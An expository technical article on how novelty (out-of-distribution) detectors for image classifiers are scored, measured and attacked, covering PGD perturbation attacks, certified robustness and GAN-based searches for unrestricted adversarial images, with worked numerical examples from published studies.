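# Generative and semantic search for inputs that slip past novelty detectors

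## Novelty detectors, their errors and how they are measured

A novelty detector, also called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, is a program that flags inputs unlike a machine-learning system's training data. It usually works alongside an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. The classifier mislabels pictures of anything outside that list, and the detector is meant to catch them. Researchers can test these systems on a fixed collection of pictures, or they can search for pictures that make the systems fail, using image generators, image editors and language models to produce natural-looking candidates. Many of the best-known searches attack a classifier or a vision-language model without a novelty detector, so what a search shows about novelty detection depends on which system was tested.

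Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, illustrate the task with a traffic-sign classifier that receives a photograph of a cat. Traffic signs are the inliers, the kind of input the classifier learned from, and the cat is an outlier. The detector computes a number f(x) from the image x, larger for inputs more likely to be outliers, and flags the image if f(x) exceeds a threshold. It can go wrong in two ways. If it accepts the cat, that is a miss; if it flags a genuine stop sign, that is a false alarm. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms and more misses. Designers rarely know which outliers will turn up, so they commonly set the threshold on inliers alone, at a level that accepts, say, 95% of them. (Many papers reverse the sign of the score, so that high means familiar. Here high always means novel.)

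### Where the score comes from

The simplest novelty score is the classifier's own lack of confidence. A classifier produces a number for each class, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) took the largest probability and treated a low value as a sign of novelty. A single probability is a poor guide on its own. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well because real digits tended to get even higher confidence. Its weakness is that uncertainty about which label fits differs from uncertainty about whether any label fits. As Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong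 Questions*, a photograph showing several objects from the classifier's list gets low confidence although it is an inlier, while a cat-or-dog classifier may label an aeroplane with high confidence.

Other detectors measure distance. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, before it chooses a label, and images that the network treats alike have features that are close together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales each feature list to length one and uses the distance from a new image to its k-th nearest training image as the score, with k set to 50 in one experiment. An older variant, the Mahalanobis distance, fits a normal distribution to the features of each class and measures how far the image lies from the nearest one. Both methods depend on features that the network learned for another purpose.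 Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score did barely better than chance.

A third family models the inliers directly. For likelihood scores, a model learns a probability density p(x) over images, and the score is the negative logarithm of that density, so improbable images score high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned the house numbers a higher likelihood than unseen CIFAR-10 photographs, at 2.389 bits per dimension against 3.464 (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). *Geometry over Density*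 (2026) calls this effect the "likelihood paradox". For reconstruction scores, a model learns to compress or damage inliers and rebuild them, and the score is the difference between the input and its rebuilt version, with no density involved. These scores assume that inliers lie near a low-dimensional surface in the space of all images and that outliers do not fit it, an assumption spelled out in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

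None of these scores is optimal. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that no score trades misses against false alarms better than the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), the density of the image x among outliers divided by its density among inliers. A designer can estimate the denominator from training data but usually has no data for estimating the numerator.

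### Two measures, on ten scores

Suppose a detector gives five traffic signs and five cats the following scores.

| Input | Novelty scores |
|---|---|
| Traffic signs (inliers) | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Cats (outliers) | 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

With the threshold at 0.45, the detector makes one false alarm, on the sign at 0.70, and one miss, on the cat at 0.35. These counts change with the threshold, so Hendrycks and Gimpel preferred a measure that doesn't need one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and chance gives 0.5. Five cats and five signs make 25 pairs. The cat at 0.35 scores higher than three signs, the cats at 0.50 and 0.60 score higher than four each, and the other two cats score higher than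 all five. The cat therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

FPR@95 is the share of outliers accepted when the threshold lets through 95% of inliers. With only five signs, the detector has to accept all of them, so the threshold rises to 0.70. Three of the five cats then pass, giving an FPR@95 of 60%. The same ten scores give a decent AUROC but a bad FPR@95 because of one high-scoring sign. If that sign had scored 0.45, FPR@95 would have been 20%, while AUROC would have risen only to 0.92. FPR stands for "false positive rate", following a convention that counts inliers as positives. Paplhám and colleagues count outliers as positives, so in their paper a false positive is a false alarm.

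Real detectors often do no better than the invented detector. Li and colleagues ran confidence-type scores on 14 classifiers, with ImageNet-1K (photographs in a thousand classes) as the inliers. The average FPR@95 was over 60%.

### Why an average hides the worst outlier

AUROC is an average over outliers, so each outlier in a test set with n outliers can change it by at most 1/n. An AUROC of 0.999 on 5,000 outliers is therefore compatible with five outliers that the detector scores as more familiar than every inlier. In that case, FPR@95 would be 0.1%. Both figures suggest that the problem is solved, but somebody who wants to get an outlier past the detector needs only one of those five.

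A test can only reveal a detector's errors on the inputs in the test set. Yoon and colleagues observe that a collection of cat photographs cannot include every combination of eye colour and fur colour, and that many such features vary continuously, so there are always untested variations between the images. Collecting more images may not help much, since *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) calls the space of potential outliers prohibitively large.

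A published average can combine very different results. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average FPR@95 of 42.5% for ReAct, a detector that works on a classifier's internal features. The rate was 16.7% on photographs from the nature site iNaturalist and 77.6% on SSB-hard, a set of classes close to the inlier classes, though some of that gap may come from inliers mistakenly included in SSB-hard. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and found that the category of outlier accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor.

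De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, varied the inliers instead. Every detector they tested had an FPR@95 of at least 89% on at least one of seventeen inlier datasets. Each of these figures is an average over many outliers, so a study of this kind can find datasets on which a detector does badly, but finding the worst individual image requires a search.

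### A miss and a confident mistake

A miss occurs when a detector accepts an outlier. A classifier makes a confident mistake when it gives a wrong label even though it could have abstained. Du's example of an overconfident model is a vision system for driving that labels a helicopter as one of its known object classes.

In one common arrangement, the classifier's confidence serves as the novelty score, and low confidence counts as abstaining. Every miss is then also a confident mistake, because an outlier has no correct label on the list. The same is true of any detector whose flag makes the classifier withhold its label. A confident mistake is not always a miss, however. If a classifier confidently labels a stop sign as a speed limit, the detector is right to accept the image, since a stop sign is an inlier. A separate detector, such as one based on feature distance, may also flag a cat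 that the classifier labels a stop sign with 99% confidence. A search that fools a classifier therefore demonstrates a miss only if the image is an outlier and the detector relies on that classifier's confidence. Otherwise, showing a miss requires running the detector on the image.

Measurements also show that spotting outliers differs from spotting a classifier's errors. Paplhám and colleagues ranked fourteen methods by how well they spot a classifier's avoidable errors and by how well they spot outliers. On CIFAR-10 photographs the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for outliers resembling the inliers and 0.04 for more distant ones. Other ways of counting the errors raised the correlations to between 0.22 and 0.53, still far too low to treat the rankings as interchangeable. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found that newer detectors had scored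 better on earlier benchmarks because they accepted more of the inliers that the classifier got wrong, not because they caught more outliers. A novelty detector is correct to accept such an image, since it is an inlier, but doing so lets the classifier's error through.

### New objects and new settings

An input can differ from the training data by showing a new kind of object, such as a cat among traffic signs. This is called semantic shift. It can also differ by showing a familiar kind of object in unfamiliar conditions, such as a stop sign under snow or drawn in pencil. This is called covariate shift, and it leaves the correct label unchanged. Users generally want the classifier to decline to label the cat but still read the snowy sign. Li and colleagues make the same point about images from a different hospital, which a medical model ought to handle and not merely flag.

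Detectors do not reliably separate new classes from familiar classes in new styles or settings. Yang and colleagues assembled 31,807 images from 637 classes absent from ImageNet-1K, chosen to resemble ImageNet photographs in every other respect. At comparable visual distance from the training images, newer detectors reacted more strongly to familiar classes in new styles, such as drawings, than to the new classes. Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich. The classifier's label stayed the same, but the scores of two detectors, ReAct and ViM, shifted towards the outlier end by nearly 40% in a ranking against the new-class images. A search that ends with an oddly lit or framed picture may therefore show only that the detector is sensitive to the setting, and nothing about how it responds to new objects.

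It can be unclear whether an input is novel. A classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. Yang and colleagues note that a cat then belongs to a new class, since cats were not among the training classes, but is arguably familiar given what the classifier learned.

### Generators, latent codes and CLIP

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The first, the generator, turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The second learns to distinguish these images from real photographs, and its output is used to train the generator. After training, users keep the generator. Small changes to the code usually make small changes to the image, so a search can adjust the code step by step and test a new image each time. Yoon and colleagues used a GAN called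 StyleGAN2 with a code of 64 numbers to make images of 3,072 pixel values. Searching the 64 numbers is far easier than searching the pixel values directly, and most of the resulting images still look like photographs.

A diffusion model learns to recover a clean image x from a noisy mixture x_t = α_t·x + β_t·ε, where ε is random noise and the noise level t sets the proportions. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise over many steps. Text-to-image versions also take a written prompt that guides each step, so a search can vary the prompt's wording as well as numerical inputs.

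Diffusion models can also serve as novelty detectors. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022) describes a method that adds noise to the input at several levels, restores it with a model trained only on inliers, and scores the difference between the original and the restored versions. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) show why this can fail even with an ideal denoiser. The average restoration error on outliers minus the average on inliers is the sum of two terms. The first reflects the mismatch between the two kinds of image and is never negative. The second compares how inherently hard each kind is to restore and is negative when the outliers are simpler images. If the second term outweighs the first, outliers get lower novelty scores than inliers on average.

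CLIP is a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers, trained so that the lists for a picture and its caption are close together. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, which is highest when they point the same way. A detector can compare an image with the names of all the inlier classes and flag it if none matches. De la Jara and colleagues distinguish how strong the best match is from how far it stands out above the other names. On a dataset of bird species, a score based on the strength of the match had an FPR@95 of 2%, against 23% for one based on how far it stood out. On ImageNet, how far the match stood out was better at separating inliers from novel inputs.

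### Who knows the right answer?

A fixed test set comes with labels, and an attack that changes each pixel slightly can keep the label of the original image. A search over latent codes or prompts produces new images, so someone must determine what each one shows to tell a miss from a correct acceptance. An input found this way is called valid if it really has the label, or the outlier status, that the search assumed.

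A generator trained on cats, or prompted for a cat, may not always produce one. The risk is greater in a search that keeps the images the detector scores as familiar, because an image can look familiar when it contains an inlier. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, argue that filtering hard outliers automatically would require a detector that already solves the problem the images are meant to pose. They inspected all 5,879 images of their own test set by eye, using a classifier's top five predictions as a reminder of the thousand inlier classes, and dropped every image they could not decide on.

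Bitterwolf and colleagues still needed rules for deciding which images count as outliers. For example, one ImageNet class has both "orangutan" and *Pongo pygmaeus*, the scientific name of the Bornean species alone, among its keywords. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits the first keyword but not the second, and they decided that such a picture cannot count as an outlier.

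## Attacks that change each pixel slightly

A photograph of a cat still shows a cat if every pixel value changes by one unit on a scale from 0 to 255. A norm-bounded attack relies on this. It starts from an image x with a known label and searches for a version within a small fixed distance of x that makes the system fail.

To produce a miss, the attacker takes an outlier x and looks for the list of pixel changes δ that solves

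minimise f(x + δ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where f is the novelty score. The largest single change is the L∞ norm of δ, which gives the attack its name. The altered image must also be a valid one, with no pixel value outside the permitted range. Some papers run that range from 0 to 1 and write ε as 8/255, while others run it from 0 to 255 and write 8. To produce a false alarm, the attacker starts from an inlier and maximises f under the same limit.

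### Projected gradient descent

Most of these attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs the gradient of f. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each pixel value increases. Computing it normally requires full access to the network's weights, and an attack with that access is called a white-box attack.

1. Start from x, or from a random point within the allowed distance of it.
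2. Compute the gradient of f at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that lowers f, so down where the slope is positive and up where it is negative.
4. Reset any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for values outside the pixel range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, typically between ten and a thousand times.

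Suppose a cat has a novelty score of 0.60 and the detector flags anything above 0.45. Take three of its pixel values, 100, 150 and 200, with slopes of 0.05, −0.01 and 0.02 per unit, and let α be 2 and ε be 3. The first step gives 98, 152 and 198, and the score falls by 2 × (0.05 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.16 to 0.44, so the detector already accepts the cat. The second step would give 96, 154 and 196, but each of these is 4 units from its original, so the projection returns them to 97, 153 and 197. The score ends at 0.36. (The example keeps the slopes constant. In a real network they change from point to point, which is why the attack takes many small steps.)

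Real images have far more pixel values, and their small effects add up. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values. If the average slope were only 0.0001 per unit, moving every value by one unit in the direction that lowers the score would reduce it by about 0.31.

### What the attacks do to detectors

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked two detectors that rely on the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier. ODIN divides the classifier's outputs by a large constant before the softmax and adjusts the input slightly, which separates inliers from outliers better than raw confidence does. The other detector, a "confidence-calibrated" classifier, learns to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes for synthetic outliers from a GAN. The attack raised the classifier's probability for a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 class, which also lowers the novelty score.

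Before the attack, the detectors caught close to 85% of outliers at a threshold that accepted 95% of inliers. With ε at 16 on the 0–255 scale, ODIN missed 97.4% of perturbed ImageNet photographs and 99.8% of perturbed handwritten digits. The confidence-calibrated classifier missed at most 47.5% of any outlier set, and only 5.2% of the digits, but it is probably less resistant than these figures suggest. An attacker with no limit on distance could replace the outlier with an inlier, so the miss rate could have reached 100%, yet the unlimited attack did not get close to that. The search must therefore have been failing, and Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the gradients carried too little information to guide it.

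They also attacked classifiers without a novelty detector. One had been trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, a defence called adversarial training. With ε at 8, the attack made this classifier assign the chosen class to 22.9% of CIFAR-10 photographs but 87.9% of random-noise images, so a defence that works around inliers may not work around outliers. They also attacked Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service without full access to the model, by estimating the slopes from its outputs. The service classed 30 harmless images as objectionable, after about 3,000 queries on average.

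Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked detectors to make them accept unfamiliar images or reject familiar ones. In their illustration, an attacker alters a picture of a mailbox so that the detector accepts it and the classifier reads it as a stop sign, or alters a real stop sign so that the detector rejects it. The attack used ten steps of PGD and changed each pixel value by at most one unit, the smallest change an 8-bit image allows. The strongest existing detector combined ODIN with outlier exposure, which trains the classifier to give equal probabilities to all classes on a large collection of miscellaneous pictures. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.34, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

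Their remedy, ALOE, trains the classifier on the worst perturbations an attack can find. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

E_in[ max_δ −log p_θ(y | x + δ) ] + λ · E_out[ max_δ H(u, p_θ(x + δ)) ].

The first term is the classifier's loss on inliers x with label y, after a perturbation δ is chosen to make that loss as large as possible. The second term is the equivalent for training outliers, with H as the loss. H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's probabilities and the uniform distribution u, so it grows as the classifier becomes confident about an outlier. PGD approximates the maximum in both terms, and λ, set to 0.5, weights the second term relative to the first.

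| Inliers | FPR@95, ODIN with outlier exposure: no attack / attack | FPR@95, ODIN with ALOE: no attack / attack |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.02% / 14.14% | 0.01% / 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.17% / 99.02% | 4.48% / 41.59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.59% / 99.49% | 58.48% / 88.50% |

The attacked figures reflect perturbations to both inliers and outliers. Perturbing the inliers raises their novelty scores, so the threshold that accepts 95% of them is also higher and lets more outliers through. Sehwag and colleagues left the inliers unmodified, so the miss rates they report are not comparable with these figures.

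ALOE nearly solves the problem for traffic signs but fails on CIFAR-100, where it also makes the detector worse at catching ordinary outliers. Perturbing the training outliers makes the detector much better at resisting attacks. On CIFAR-10, with plain softmax confidence as the score, the AUROC under attack was 0.67 after training on perturbed inliers alone, 0.78 after adding unperturbed outliers, and 0.91 after perturbing those outliers too.

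When Chen and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs to fool the classifier instead of the detectors, the detectors flagged only 4% to 13% of them. Chen and colleagues count this as correct behaviour because the altered photographs are still inliers.

### Attacks on other kinds of score

Scores based on features are open to a more general attack. *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses a variant of PGD to give a chest X-ray nearly the same features as an ImageNet photograph, such as one of Santa Claus. The network reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 features, so a vast number of images must share any given set of features, and no score computed only from the features can tell those images apart. This counting argument shows that matching outliers exist, but not that one lies close to a particular X-ray. The evidence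 for that comes from the experiment, in which softmax confidence separated the altered X-rays from inliers with an AUROC of 0.64, and altered noise images from inliers with an AUROC of 0.50.

Liang and colleagues could also make Glow, a density model that keeps as many dimensions as the image has, give outliers any likelihood they wanted. They argue that reconstruction scores are safer. If an X-ray had the features of the Santa Claus photograph, the model would rebuild Santa Claus, and the large difference from the X-ray would expose the outlier. They left testing this to future work, and the argument covers only attacks that match features. An attacker could instead run PGD on the reconstruction error itself.

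Large pretrained models have the same weakness, which matters because many users download the same few. In *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023) attacked a detector that compares an image's CLIP features with those of the inlier class names. They altered random noise to bring its features closer to those of one class name, which was the only thing they needed to know about the task. The detector separated natural outliers from inliers with an AUROC above 0.95 but accepted almost all of the altered noise. Perturbations computed on CLIP also worked against DINOv2, a vision model trained without text, so an attacker may not need the exact model. The images still look like noise, so a person would reject them at a glance.

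### Certified detection

A failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is robust, since a better search might have succeeded. A certificate for an image x is a proven limit on the score of every image within ε of x, including those no attack has tried. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, built detectors with such certificates. These detectors treat low classifier confidence as a sign of novelty, so the certificate is an upper limit on confidence.

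The method, interval bound propagation, follows a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Each pixel's range runs from x_i − ε to x_i + ε. A layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. The largest possible sum uses the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative weight, and the smallest possible sum does the reverse. For example, if a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. These limits become the input ranges for the next layer.

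At the last layer, the method finds an upper limit d_kl on how far the output for class k can exceed the output for class l. The confidence in class k is then at most 1 / Σ_l exp(−d_kl). If there are ten classes and no output can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved a limit of 22.7% for one photograph of a chimpanzee, an outlier for CIFAR-10, under all changes of up to 0.01 per pixel value on the 0–1 scale. The lowest possible value is 10%, which occurs when the classifier assigns equal confidence to all ten classes.

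The limits are valid but can be very loose, because the method treats every value as varying independently. If two neurons always output the same value, and that value can vary by 0.2, their difference is always zero, but the method allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors grow from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the guaranteed AUROC is zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep the computed limits low on training outliers.

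The guaranteed AUROC was 0.97 for changes of up to 0.03 with photographs of house numbers as inliers and CIFAR-100 pictures as outliers. CIFAR-10 inliers were much harder. One version of the detector had an ordinary AUROC of 0.86 against CIFAR-100 outliers and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.42 for changes of up to 0.01. Attacks reduced its AUROC to 0.48, so the true worst case lies roughly between 0.42 and 0.48. That is worse than chance, but still provably better than outlier exposure alone, which the attacks reduced to 0.11. A stricter version raised the guarantee to 0.54 but lowered the ordinary AUROC to 0.70, probably because the training outliers included stray pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so training also made the network less confident on inliers. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) describes a later design with guarantees and almost no loss in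 accuracy or ordinary detection.

A failed attack doesn't always mean that a detector is robust. A network's output can be completely flat around an outlier, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Bitterwolf and colleagues used 500 steps, five restarts and perturbations taken from other models, but they still warn that their attacks may overstate the robustness of some detectors.

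### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Recent figures vary widely, partly because the attacks differ in strength. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) combines adversarial training with a method that steers the network towards weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. It scores each input by its distance to the k-th nearest training image. With ε at 8/255, FPR@95 averaged about 28% on CIFAR-10 and 50% on CIFAR-100 across five attacks and a no-attack condition. The best earlier defence in the paper's comparison averaged 43% and 68%.

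Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) report worse results for detectors in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. At the same ε on CIFAR-10, attacks that make outliers look familiar reduced the AUROC of existing detectors to between 0.03 and 0.20. Their own method, ROSS, adds random noise to 25 copies of an image and takes the median of the 25 scores. It also uses the spread of the scores, which tends to be larger for outliers. Its AUROC under attack was between 0.51 and 0.59, which is a large improvement but still close to guessing. These attacks follow the gradient of the underlying score and do not account for the added noise, so an attack designed for ROSS might lower the figures further.

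Both studies tested ODIN, which allows a rough comparison. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of network and the same ε, its AUROC under PGD was 0.55 in the tests by Li, Chang and Chen and 0.06 in those by Stoica and colleagues. The outlier collections and the number of steps (10 versus 40) differed, but the gap is so large that the 2025 attacks by Li, Chang and Chen were probably much weaker. The 28% is therefore probably an optimistic estimate.

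### Is a small distance the right limit?

The norm bound is useful mainly because nobody has to inspect thousands of perturbed images to label them. Each image keeps its original's label, including any mistake in it, as the stray CIFAR-10 pictures show. The bound also makes results comparable, at least in principle, since two groups can use the same images and the same ε. Finally, it makes proofs possible, because interval bounds need a set of images with a simple mathematical description, which nobody has for "all photographs of chimpanzees".

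*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case against limiting attackers to slight changes. It discusses classifiers and considers what a real attacker would be free to do. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter has to keep the match watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen. A spammer can compose an image from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. None of these attackers needs to stay close to an original image, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change.

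Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, yet for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading norm-bounded defence for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its limit. They changed only background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, and left the digits readable. The defended classifier got every one wrong. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, and it took a median of six attempts and required no knowledge of the network.

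Their simplest objection is the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified images until the system gets one wrong. This attack also applies directly to novelty detectors. In CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, the strongest undefended detector accepted 4.17% of unmodified outliers, so an attacker would need about 24 tries on average. On CIFAR-100, ALOE, a defence against small perturbations, made this attack easier by raising the share of unmodified outliers accepted from 48% to 58%.

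Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with part of this in a separate passage, arguing that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A simple gradient attack produces a single image from each starting point, a tiny part of the space, but an undefended classifier is very likely to get that image wrong. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for a defence then depends on how often attacks occur. In one worked example, a defence called adversarial logit pairing was worth the lost accuracy if attacks made up at least 7.1% of use. That estimate was too favourable, because attacks with more steps later removed nearly all of the defence's apparent robustness, as Sehwag and colleagues recount. Goodfellow also defends work on small perturbations as basic research into how networks fail, whatever its value for security.

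The two sides disagree more about what it means for a detector to pass these tests than about what it means to fail them. An attacker who may submit any image may also submit a slightly perturbed one, so a detector that fails when each pixel value can change by only one unit also fails under the looser rules, provided the attacker can compute or estimate the gradient. A detector that passes, even with a certificate, has been shown to be safe only near the outliers the testers chose. For example, the certificate for the chimpanzee photograph does not cover a second photograph of the same animal taken a moment later.

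## Searching a GAN for images that robust classifiers get wrong

A certificate covers one image and its close neighbours, so an attacker can look for errors elsewhere. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) did this by using a GAN to make new images from scratch. The target classifiers had no novelty detector and had to label every image, whereas a contest launched the same year allowed classifiers to abstain. The paper's motivating example is an attacker who manufactures a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an old one. The new sign's lettering and size can be unlike those of any existing sign, as long as people still recognise it as a stop sign and the classifier doesn't.

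### Two definitions

Both of the paper's definitions use an oracle o(x), which stands for human judgement. The oracle gives the correct label for every image in a set O, the images that look realistic to people. The classifier f(x) gives a label for any image at all. If T is a set of labelled test images, the perturbation-based adversarial examples are

A_p = { x in O : some x′ in T has ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

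In words, x lies within ε of a test image x′, people give both the same label, and the classifier gets x′ right and x wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples need to meet only the last condition:

A_u = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }.

Every image in A_p is in O and has o(x) ≠ f(x), so it is also in A_u. An image in A_u need not be in A_p, since the newly made stop sign may be far from every test photograph. Even an unmodified test photograph belongs to A_u if the classifier gets it wrong.

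Other researchers have since used the term differently. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) accepts any recognisable image, however unrealistic. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) requires an original image that the classifier got right and a change that people do not notice, which rules out images made from scratch. Here the term covers any input that people label clearly and the model labels wrongly.

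### The three-part loss

Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN. Its generator g(z, y) takes a latent code z and a desired label y. During training, a second classifier c learns to label both real and generated images, and the generator learns to make images that c labels as y. After training, the attacker leaves the generator alone and searches over z. To find an image that people read as y_source and the target classifier reads as y_target, the search minimises

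L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

- L₀ = −log f(y_target | g(z, y_source)),
- L₁ = (1/m) Σ max(|z_i − z_i⁰| − ε, 0),
- L₂ = −log c(y_source | g(z, y_source)).

Here f(y | x) and c(y | x) are the two classifiers' confidence in label y. L₀ is small when the target classifier is confident in the wrong label. L₁ keeps the code near a random starting point z⁰ by penalising moves larger than ε in any of the code's m numbers. Without this term, every search might end at the same image. L₂ is small when the second classifier is still confident in the intended class, which makes it less likely that the image has turned into something else.

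Take a code of only three numbers, starting at (0.50, −1.20, 0.30), with ε at 0.1 and λ₁ at 100. If the search moves to (0.55, −0.90, 0.30), the first number is still within its allowance and the second has exceeded it by 0.20. L₁ is then 0.20/3, or about 0.067, which adds 6.7 to the loss. Raising the target's confidence in the wrong label from 1% to 99% would reduce L₀ by only 4.6, so the move is not worthwhile. (Real codes have many more numbers, so moving one of them costs less.)

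The search is a white-box attack that follows the gradient for 100 to 500 steps. If the target still does not give the wrong label, the search starts again from a new random code. λ₂ was zero in every MNIST attack, so the second classifier, which had helped to train the generator, did nothing during those searches to stop one digit from turning into another. For house numbers and faces, λ₂ was 100.

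An optional extra adds noise to the generated image:

x = g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ).

The list τ has one number for each pixel value, and the search adjusts it together with z. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than ε_attack. The noise lets the search reach images that the generator cannot make. An ordinary norm-bounded attack is a special case in which the "generator" only looks up stored test images and the search adjusts only the noise. The limit ε_attack was 0.03 for house numbers and faces but 0.3 for MNIST, a sizable change on a scale from 0 to 1.

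### What the search found

Song and colleagues tested classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA), with the faces classified as female or male. They chose these tasks because people can label such images fairly easily. Five workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each generated image, and the majority vote counted as the correct label. Workers could also choose "N/A" if an image did not look legitimate or fitted no class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority vote was right 99.6% of the time. The generated images were less clear, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them.

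Two of the digit classifiers had certificates limiting how often changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value could fool them. The limit was 35.0% of images for a classifier by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, and 5.8% for one by Kolter and Wong. Song and colleagues collected 1,000 misclassified images for each digit and each classifier, without adding noise. The workers' vote matched the intended digit for 86.6% of the images that fooled the Raghunathan classifier and 88.8% of those that fooled the Kolter–Wong classifier.

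The other targets had adversarial training but no certificates. For these the attacker chose the wrong label in advance, and the results were similar.

| Adversarially trained classifier | Accuracy on original images | Success of PGD | Success of GAN search, no added noise | Success of GAN search, added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
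| CelebA | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

In these experiments, "success" is the share of already misclassified images that people assigned to the intended class. It measures validity rather than how often a search from a random code finds an error, because the search restarts after each failure. The 5.8% limit is a share of all the images an attacker might start from, so the gap between 5.8% and 88.8% does not mean that the GAN search is fifteen times as effective. The PGD figures have the same problem, and they also come from attacks that could cause any wrong label.

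Song and colleagues also tested five other classifiers on the valid images that the adversarially trained MNIST network had misclassified. Without added noise, these classifiers got between 4.9% and 22.9% of the images wrong. With noise, the range was 15.1% to 37.0%. The highest figure was for the Kolter–Wong classifier, which misclassifies only 1.8% of ordinary digits. The 4.9% came from a network with the same architecture as the target but no adversarial training. The noise-free search therefore mostly found weaknesses particular to the network it attacked, rather than images that are hard to classify in general.

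### Why the certificates still hold

The certificates apply only within 0.1 of a given digit, and a generated digit can be much further away. Dunn and colleagues measured this distance for ten digits from their own GAN attack, chosen because they looked like the training images. Even the closest match in the training set differed by 0.838 at some pixel, more than eight times the certified distance. A certificate for the generated image itself would not help either, because it would only guarantee that nearby images get the same wrong label.

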